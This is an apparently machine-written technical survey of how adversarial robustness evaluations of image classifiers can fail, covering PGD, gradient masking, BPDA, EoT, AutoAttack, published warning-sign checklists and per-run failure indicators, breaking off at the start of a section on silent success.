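# Automated sanity tests and failure indicators for adversarial robustness evaluations

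## Why a robustness evaluation can be wrong

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers measure it by running an attack, an algorithm that searches for harmful alterations, and counting the inputs for which it finds none. A high count can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Over the past decade, researchers have therefore built automated sanity tests and failure indicators, which evaluate the attack rather than the model.

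An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Most work on adversarial robustness concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a deliberately chosen change, too small for a person to see, could alter a network's prediction at will. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, even some with different training data. The usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a pair of panda photographs that look identical, one of which a network labels correctly and the other incorrectly.

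The stated limit belongs to the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Capabilities are usually defined by an epsilon-ball, meaning the attacker may use any input within distance epsilon of the original. Under the most common distance, $\ell_\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than epsilon. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual epsilon is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker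 has full knowledge, as cryptographers do.

An epsilon-ball is a crude model of real attackers, who seldom care about pixel distances, but it makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. If a defense is claimed to be robust within epsilon, even one adversarial example counts against the claim, provided it lies inside the ball. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack.

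### What an attack computes

An attack turns the search for an adversarial example into an optimization problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y_t;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y_t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants the model to answer. The loss $L$ falls as the model gets closer to answering $y_t$. One constraint keeps the change inside the epsilon-ball, and the other keeps every pixel of the changed image between 0 and 1. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces $y_t$ with the true class $y$ and increases the loss instead of decreasing it. The usual loss is cross-entropy,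 the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the class in question. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3.

The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its untargeted step as

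$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In the formula, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel value, which measures how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the threat model's limits to the nearest allowed point.

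Suppose epsilon is 8 and the step size is 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel that began at 100, is now at 107 and has a positive gradient moves to 109, and the projection brings it back to its limit of 108. Another pixel, which began at 253, is now at 254 and also has a positive gradient, moves to 256. The projection brings it back to 255, the brightest possible value, although epsilon alone would allow 261. A third began at 40, is now at 37 and has a negative gradient. It moves to 35, and the projection leaves it there because its lower limit is 32. PGD repeats this for all pixels at once, recomputing the gradient each time. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size epsilon.

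PGD is one member of a family, and Pintor and colleagues describe the loop that the whole family shares:

1. The attack chooses a starting point: the original image, a randomly perturbed copy of it, or an image from the target class.
2. If the model is not differentiable or not smooth enough to yield good gradients, the attacker may put a substitute model in its place, run the search on the substitute and try the result on the real model afterwards.
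3. The attack computes a gradient of the loss and takes a step.
4. It projects the result back into the allowed set, then returns to step 3 until it has used up its iterations.
5. It returns the best point on the whole path, meaning the perturbed image that fools the model with the lowest loss.

Each stage can fail without an error message. The starting point may be poor, the substitute may differ from the model being evaluated, the gradient may not give a useful direction, the steps may be too short or too few, and the code may return the wrong point. The six indicators of Pintor and colleagues, described in their own section below, detect failures at particular stages of this loop.

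There was still good reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This assumes that the network's gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples. Even when they are, the attack's settings matter. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that with a fixed step size the loss flattens out after a few iterations, often at a poor value, so running 1,000 iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

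### Why the result is only an upper bound

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images when they are not attacked. Suppose also that 65 of those 90 have adversarial examples within the epsilon-ball, though an evaluator would not know this. The true robust accuracy is then 25%. The table gives invented results for attacks of different strengths.

| Attack | Images for which it finds an adversarial example | Robust accuracy reported |
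|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| Weak attack | 20 | 70% |
| Strong attack | 60 | 30% |
| Strong attack plus a different, mediocre one | 63 | 27% |
| Perfect search | 65 | 25% |

An adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed it to the model and see the wrong label, but a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, and each stronger attack moves it down towards the true value. The fourth row also shows that an attack that is worse overall can succeed on images where a better one failed, so a careful evaluator counts an image as lost if any attack fools the model on it.

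A perfect search is infeasible for ordinary networks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can take any of the 17 integer values within 8 of its original, the ball contains roughly $10^{3780}$ images. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for that case.

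For some models, a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested one such network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their attacks left 93.96% robust accuracy and the proven minimum was 93.32%, so the true value lies between the two. For most published defenses, only the upper bound from attacks exists.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the loss under the worst allowed input the adversarial risk and the loss under one particular attack a surrogate for it. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Unlike an ordinary test set, which gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary error, the surrogate always errs in the defense's favour. For one defense on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standardized version of the original evaluation gave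 75% accuracy, but an attack that estimates gradients from queries instead of computing them reduced it to 0%.

The bound can also fall in stages as the attack improves. One 2019 defense trained several networks together and pushed them to disagree with one another. Its evaluation ran PGD and closely related attacks for only 10 steps and reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.01. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to 26% by tripling PGD's step size, then to 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repetitions per image. Adding an attack developed after the defense was published reduced it to 0%. The model was the same throughout, and the first three reductions needed only better settings for an attack that the defense's evaluators already had.

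### Gradient masking and its repairs

Gradient masking is a harder problem than bad attack settings. It is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defenses whose design necessarily produces this effect and traces it to three causes: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

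Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or incorrect because part of the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. For example, a defense called thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the model forward unchanged but replacing the problematic layer $f^i$ with a smooth function $g$ that approximates it when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps. If a defense only cleans up the image, for example by JPEG compression, its output is close to its input, so $g$ can be the identity function. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the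 attack needs more steps, but they are accurate enough for it to work. At an epsilon of 0.031 and without further training measures, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy against the attack its designers had built for it, but 0% against BPDA.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness inside the model. One defense resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random positions before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw says little about the next. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) repairs this by averaging over draws:

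$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x),$$

where each $r_i$ is an independent draw of the model's randomness. The designers of the resizing defense had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of patterns, and had dismissed attacks over more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran EoT and got 0%.

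Vanishing and exploding gradients appear in very deep computations, typically when a defense feeds an image through a network repeatedly. The gradient is a product of many factors, so it tends to shrink toward zero or grow without limit. One solution is to substitute $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen so that the repeated computation leaves $h(z)$ unchanged and the attacker can differentiate $h$ instead. BPDA can also work, as it did against PixelDefend, which "purifies" each image with a generative model. PixelDefend's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9% once attackers approximated the purifier's gradient.

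The cross-entropy loss can mask a model's gradients even if the model has no unusual components. When a network assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, and a computer's limited precision may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits (its raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) by a large constant pushes these probabilities towards 1 without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective on one CIFAR-10 model until they divided the logits by a constant, which made the attack's robustness estimate much more accurate without changing the model's real robustness.

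### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

BPDA and EoT work because the attacker has studied the defense and fitted the attack to it. An attack designed for a particular defense is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to have very limited value. The default settings of standard attacks come from earlier defenses, so these attacks may not handle a new one. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust.

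An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and evaluators want a minimum standard that needs neither. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is the usual choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It begins with a step of twice epsilon and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving; each time it halves the step it restarts from the best point so far.
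- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, and aims in turn at the nine most plausible wrong classes. In its basic form the loss divides the lead of the true class over its best rival by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant cancels out, which removes the weakness of cross-entropy.
- Targeted FAB also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again for nine classes.
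- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 model shows why using several attacks matters. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%, and APGD-CE alone reduced that only to 89.48%, which would have been an exceptional result. Targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0%. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 35.82%, which would have been enough to raise suspicion about the APGD-CE result.

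AutoAttack became the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that by then listed more than 120 defense models with their accuracy under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is non-adaptive, and its creators proposed it as a minimal test. Four of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been tested with AutoAttack, which succeeded only partially against two of them, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. It also does not apply directly to defenses that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

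### How often evaluations have failed

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. Seven of the defenses depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the papers' own threat models. The attacks did not break the other two defenses, which both relied on adversarial training, where a network is trained on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

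Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defenses from the leading conferences, most of which had such an evaluation, and circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques. Some evaluators had copied an adaptive attack meant for an older defense, and others had targeted the wrong component. One defense averaged its predictions over random mixtures of the input with other images. Its adaptive attack averaged finished adversarial examples from several standard attacks, when it should have averaged gradients through the mixing step. Averaging those gradients instead cut accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

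The researchers who broke all thirteen defenses chose them to illustrate different ideas and passed over near-duplicates, so their result is not a failure rate for the field. The nine defenses from ICLR 2018 are closer to a complete sample, but only of one conference in one year. Croce and Hein tested the widest sample, running AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. Accuracy under attack fell below the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. Because AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, a quarter is a low estimate of the share of these models overstated by more than 10 points. These figures cover image defenses up to 2020, nearly all tested on small benchmarks. They help explain why evaluators began to want checks that do not depend on another team finding the time to break each new defense.

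### Passive checks and active tests

It is hard to settle whether a model has adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues proposed asking instead whether the evaluation would have found them if they existed. That question is about the attack, and an evaluator can gather evidence on it in two ways.

A passive check looks for signs of failure in an attack's results or run. For example, if a one-step attack beats PGD, PGD must have become stuck. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. Most of the indicators of Pintor and colleagues are also passive, though one runs an extra attack with no limit on how much the input can change. Passive checks take little extra compute because much of the evidence already exists when the attack ends. However, they catch only the failures that someone has thought to describe, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still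 succeed when no indicator fires.

An active test gives the attack a task with a known solution and checks whether the attack finds it. In the binarization test, the main example, the evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every input has a planted adversarial example. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it has definitely failed, whereas the same result in an ordinary evaluation could mean that the model is robust. However, the retrained model is slightly different and may be easier to attack, so an attack that finds the planted example may still miss a natural one.

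A sanity test or failure indicator can pass a flawed evaluation (a miss) or flag a sound one (a false alarm). Misses do more harm because they seem to confirm a robustness estimate that is already too high.

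## Signs of failure in an attack's results

The passive checks that take the least work need little more than success rates. An evaluator runs several attacks of known relative strength against the same model and checks whether a weaker attack succeeds more often than a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that they regard as characteristic of models with masked gradients, and many later papers use this list.

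### Five results that point to a flawed attack

1. One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. PGD can start in the same direction as FGSM and then correct its course, so it should fool the model on more images. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck at a point that no small step improves, although better points exist elsewhere in the epsilon-ball.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and is free to run any black-box attack, so the extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack worse. If a method that never touches the model's gradients wins, those gradients are probably misleading.
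3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Success is always possible, and an attack that still fails on some images is searching badly.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points from the epsilon-ball. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of the ball, that many draws have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. A search that follows a useful gradient should not miss so large a target.
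5. A larger bound does not raise the success rate. The ball of radius 8 contains the ball of radius 4, so every adversarial example at the smaller bound still counts at the larger one. The success rate of a working attack should therefore never fall as the bound grows, and a much larger bound should raise it considerably.

These reasons are not equally strong. A larger ball necessarily contains a smaller one, but PGD is only expected to beat FGSM. PGD's shorter steps follow a different path, and on a particular image they may miss the point that FGSM reaches. It is therefore normal for FGSM to succeed on a few images where PGD fails.

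Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image as well as on average, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images. There should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails. If there are any, Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether the images have something in common that would explain why the gradient-based attack failed.

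When the attacker may make very large changes, an evaluator can calculate the highest accuracy any model could have under attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under attack is at most 10%, and any higher reported figure is wrong.

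A black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack is a sign that the white-box attack is weak. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own white-box attack. They also tested the model on adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained network, and this black-box attack reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the same kind of model with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 30%. The black-box result had correctly indicated that the white-box attack was weak, but it gave little idea of how weak.

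A flawed evaluation may show only some of the five signs. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training example by capping each example's influence on training and adding noise. Tursynbek and colleagues had reported that some of these networks resisted gradient-based attacks unusually well. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the effect on MNIST. Against one architecture with certain privacy settings, PGD stopped improving after about 10 steps and never reached 100% success.

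They then ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final label. At an $\ell_2$ (straight-line) distance of 1 between the original and altered images, it fooled two of these apparently robust networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images. It fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture on only 19.1% at that distance, so the two networks were much less robust than the ordinary one.

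Boenisch and colleagues also deliberately chose privacy settings that would mask gradients and trained three networks with them. PGD's success levelled off as they added steps or enlarged the bound, while the Boundary Attack succeeded on 81% to 95% of images at distance 1. But an unbounded attack reached 100% on all three networks, so an evaluator who had checked only whether unbounded attacks succeed would have found nothing wrong. The comparison between PGD and the Boundary Attack is less strict than the signs require, because PGD's limit applied to each pixel separately and the Boundary Attack's to the overall distance. The comparison with the ordinary network doesn't have this problem.

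### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included the same comparisons in a much longer checklist, with about 25 items in three groups: severe flaws that can invalidate a claim, common pitfalls, and pitfalls that matter only for some defenses. They chose each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. For many items, the evaluator only has to run a test and compare two numbers, without any theory of how the defense works.

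| What the evaluator runs | Result that points to a flaw |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack and an iterative one | The one-step attack succeeds more often |
| The attack at a series of growing bounds | Success ever falls, or the curve never reaches 100% |
| The same attack with twice as many iterations | Success rises, so the first run was too short |
| A gradient-free attack | It succeeds more often than the gradient-based attack |
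| Adversarial examples made on a similar substitute model | They succeed more often than the white-box attack |
| At least 10,000 random changes per image | They succeed more often than the white-box attack |
| The attack on a randomized defense, with its randomness fixed to one value | The attack still fails |

The check on iterations catches a flaw that the original five signs can miss. PGD with too few steps may easily outperform FGSM and still be much weaker than it would be with more steps. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual epsilon generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a step size of 1, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They mention one case in which gradient descent needed a million iterations. Since no fixed number is safe for every model, a more general test is to double the chosen number and see whether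 the attack improves.

Other items need judgment. The evaluator must state a threat model and justify its bounds, give the attack access to the whole defense, and choose a loss that suits the defense. Most importantly, the evaluator must work out why existing attacks might fail and design an adaptive attack accordingly. A script can confirm that the evaluator ran an adaptive attack, but not that the attack was well designed.

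The recommendation to try a new attack first on models known or built to be vulnerable falls between these two kinds. Building a vulnerable model takes some thought, but the check is then mechanical and follows the same logic as the active tests that researchers developed later.

Carlini and colleagues warned against treating their list as a certificate. Its first item is an instruction not to follow it mindlessly, and they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some completely ineffective defenses to satisfy every recommendation, and noted that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all. They also predicted that common flaws in the future would differ from those of 2019.

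### From warning signs to a pass list

Researchers nevertheless began to report the five signs as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight works that do this. The typical argument is that the defense shows none of the five signs, so its robustness does not come from masked gradients.

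The practice continued after their warning, for example in work on spiking neural networks. A unit in such a network emits a pulse when its internal voltage crosses a threshold. The derivative of that jump is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Researchers train these networks using a smooth approximation of the derivative, and gradient-based attackers need one too. Careful checks are therefore important, because these networks are likely candidates for shattered gradients.

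Geng and Li (2023), in *HoSNNs*, proposed units whose thresholds adjust to keep the voltage near its average on clean data. After light adversarial training, their network kept 43.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 7-step PGD attack at an epsilon of 8/255, while an ordinary spiking network with the same training kept 12.42%. They state that their network passes all five tests. For four of them, they plot accuracy under FGSM, white-box PGD and black-box PGD at bounds of up to 64/255, and the curves are in the expected order.

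They did not run the random sampling test, reasoning that it was unnecessary and "passed obviously" because gradient-based attacks work on their network. But the 7-step attack left 43.33% of the images correctly classified, and random sampling checks whether the attack missed adversarial examples for those images. The attack's success on the other images does not show whether it did.

The black-box comparison is also weaker than it looks. Geng and Li made their black-box examples by attacking separately trained spiking networks of the same architecture, so those examples also depended on an approximate gradient. If the approximation is poor, both attacks become weaker, and the white-box attack may still look stronger than the black-box one, as expected. A query-based attack would not depend on that gradient. Geng and Li's results also show that seven steps were too few. Accuracy fell to 40.02%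 with 40 steps and to 37.94% under APGD with the difference-of-logits loss, one of the stronger attacks in their tables. The drop was modest, and most of the improvement over the ordinary network remained.

Zhang, Hu and Min (2025), in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, also report no signs of failure for a training method that removes the largest component from each gradient update. They took the random-sampling sign to mean that gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples, and counted it as passed because FGSM and PGD still fooled their network, but they reported no random sampling. In their convergence test, accuracy kept falling beyond the seven steps used for their main results before it levelled off.

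This does not show that either defense masks its gradients. Both papers checked four of the signs but replaced the fifth with a claim that is true of almost any model, since nearly every attack fools nearly every model on some images. Even passing all five checks, done correctly, would have been weaker evidence against masking than the papers assume, as a case from image classification shows.

### A defense that shows none of the signs

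Parametric Noise Injection, which Rakin, He and Fan introduced in 2019, adds random noise inside a network each time it runs. For each value $v_i$ in a set of weights or layer outputs, the network uses

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in that set and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. One $\alpha$ may serve a whole layer or a single channel, or each value may have its own.

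Popovic and colleagues tested whether the noise itself added robustness by comparing each noisy network with the same network given the same adversarial training but no noise. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000. They attacked each network with FGSM and 10-step PGD, restarting each attack five times. They then repeated the attacks on the noisy networks with EoT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S.

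The table gives accuracy under PGD for the version with noise on the weights and one $\alpha$ per layer.

| Network and epsilon | Baseline without noise | With noise, plain PGD | With noise, PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

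At an epsilon of 2/255, the noise appears to add almost 5 points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy under plain PGD, but under PGD with EoT the noisy network ends up nearly 3 points below the baseline. At 4/255, an apparent gain of almost 10 points becomes a loss of more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tried 16 combinations of network, epsilon and type of noise, and in every one the noise helped against plain PGD but hurt against PGD with EoT.

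The results under FGSM are less uniform. One of the ten noisy versions of ResNet-50 stayed ahead of its baseline under FGSM with EoT. It had a separate $\alpha$ for each weight, and its accuracy at 4/255 was 62.86%, against the baseline's 61.72%. It fell behind under PGD with EoT, at 48.00% against 50.94%. All six noisy versions of DeiT-S also stayed ahead under FGSM with EoT and fell behind under PGD with EoT. Because FGSM is a much weaker attack, the PGD results are a better guide to true robustness, and in all of them the noisy networks did worse than their baselines.

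The noisy networks still get real robustness from adversarial training, as the baseline does, and keep 62.70% accuracy at 2/255. But the original evaluation overstated the contribution of the noise. Measured accuracy was higher under plain PGD than under PGD with EoT, by about 8 points at the smaller epsilon and 16 at the larger, which is enough to make a harmful component look like an improvement.

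The counterexample is weaker because Popovic and colleagues did not run the five checks on their own networks. They cite a 2019 paper by Rakin and colleagues as evidence that the defense passes, but their EoT results come from networks they trained themselves with a different, faster form of adversarial training. The pass and the failure therefore belong to different models. Their own results rule out only one of the five signs, since plain PGD beat FGSM on every noisy network. It would be surprising if the other four behaved very differently, but running all five checks on the ImageNet networks would have settled the question.

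The attack probably passes because the noise weakens the gradient without destroying it. A single draw per step gives PGD the useful direction with some error added, so ten steps still make progress, though less than they could with EoT. The weakened attack can still beat FGSM and random sampling, and it still benefits from a larger bound.

An attack can fail without showing any of the five signs. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 30%, but its accuracy under a flawed PGD attack is 55%. Its accuracy is 70% under FGSM, 62% under a black-box attack and 88% under random sampling, so PGD is the strongest of the four attacks. PGD's success rate also rises with the perturbation bound and reaches 100% without one. None of the signs appears, yet the evaluation overstates robustness by 25 percentage points. The signs appear only when an attack is so weak that it does worse than a cruder one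 or stops improving as the bound grows.

Athalye and colleagues had already warned, when they introduced the list, that the behaviours "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with EoT to the test, but concede that even this would not cover every case. It would not help with Geng and Li's network, to which they add no randomness, because every draw would return the same gradient and the average would be the single gradient their attack already used.

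## Six indicators computed from the attack's own run

An attack can outperform every weaker attack in a comparison and still miss many adversarial examples. Comparisons use only the outcome of each run, but a run also produces a gradient and a loss value at every step, and a sequence of perturbed images from which the attack returns one. Pintor and colleagues use these data to compute six indicators for each image. Each indicator is 1 if it detects a particular failure and 0 otherwise, and each has a matching repair.

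Two of the six failures depend on the model and the loss, whichever attack the evaluator runs. The other four come from the attack's code, its settings, the substitute model it searches on or the path its search takes. Pintor and colleagues present two of the six as new, attacks that return the wrong point and attacks that get trapped in flat regions. Earlier researchers had described the rest.

| Indicator | It fires when | Part of the attack | Repair |
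|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Computing the gradient | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs widely between nearly identical images | Computing the gradient | EoT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but ended on a point that is not one | Returning the result | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still falling when the attack stops | Number and size of steps | More steps or larger ones |
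| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one | Choosing a substitute model | A substitute and loss that cover the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Following the loss to a wrong answer | A different loss |

In the formulas below, lower values of the loss $L$ are better for the attacker.

### Unavailable gradients

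PGD takes its direction from the gradient, so the simplest check is whether there is a usable gradient. The indicator is 1 for an image $x$ if $\nabla_x L(x, y_t, \theta)$ is zero or if computing it returns an error. This takes one gradient computation per image, at the original image, before the attack's first step.

The check detects shattered gradients. If a defense rounds every pixel value to one of eight brightness levels, for example, the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 zeros. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, and the evaluator measures a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

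The fix is BPDA. Pintor and colleagues describe only its simplest form, which uses the identity matrix as the derivative of the problematic component. That form suits rounding or JPEG compression but not thermometer encoding, for which the attacker has to design an approximation by hand. If the cause is a rounded probability, the attacker can compute the loss from the logits instead.

The indicator triggers only when the gradient is exactly zero or computing it causes an error, so it misses tiny or misleading gradients. On a spiking neural network, for example, the attacker's smooth approximation always supplies a gradient, even if it is a poor one. The check should also treat undefined values as errors, because many programs return "not a number" without stopping, and a simple test for zero would not detect it.

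### Unstable predictions

A gradient may exist and still not help if the loss changes erratically from one point to the next. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues draw $s$ random neighbours from a small ball of radius $r$ around the image and compute the loss at each. With $L_0$ as the loss at the image itself and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ as the losses at the neighbours, the relative variability is

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

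The indicator fires if $V(x)$ is at least $\tau = 10\%$. It uses 100 neighbours and a radius of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

In an example with only five neighbours, the loss is 0.80 at the image and 0.95, 0.60, 1.10, 0.78 and 0.40 at the neighbours. The relative differences are 18.75%, 25%, 37.5%, 2.5% and 50%, which average about 27%, so the indicator fires. On a smooth model, the losses at the neighbours might be 0.801, 0.799, 0.802, 0.800 and 0.798. The average difference is then 0.15%, and the indicator does not fire.

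Randomized models produce high values because their loss changes from run to run, even on the same image. Deterministic models can also produce high values if their loss is jagged, for example because tiny changes to the input switch some units on or off. EoT is the repair for both. For a deterministic model, which has no randomness to average over, the attacker averages over random perturbations of the input, which smooths the loss.

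To set the threshold, Pintor and colleagues averaged $V$ over ten images for each of nine models. The average was 1.00 for a defense that transforms each image at random, 0.41 for one that keeps only the strongest outputs of each layer, and between 0 and about 0.03 for the other seven models. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated the two groups. They chose 0.1 because they consider missing a flawed evaluation far worse than flagging a sound one. However, they then demonstrated the indicators on the same nine models, so their results don't show how often $V$ for another model would fall between 0.03 and 0.41.

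The radius deserves as much attention as the threshold. Pintor and colleagues say they chose it to match the step sizes of the evaluations they examined, but the step sizes they list range from 0.003 to 0.3. Those steps are also measured per pixel value, while the radius limits the total length of the change. A single PGD step of 0.003 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 0.17, more than 150 times the radius. The pseudo-code in their appendix instead draws neighbours from a small cube, changing each pixel value by up to 0.0005, which gives a typical total length of about 0.016. The radius hardly matters for a randomized model, whose loss varies at any distance. For a jagged deterministic model, it may decide whether the indicator fires, since the loss varies more over a wider area.

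Dividing by $L_0$ can also cause false alarms. If the model gives its predicted class a probability near 1, the loss may be 0.0001 at the image and 0.0002 at its neighbours. The variability is then 100%, although the model's output has barely changed.

### Silent success

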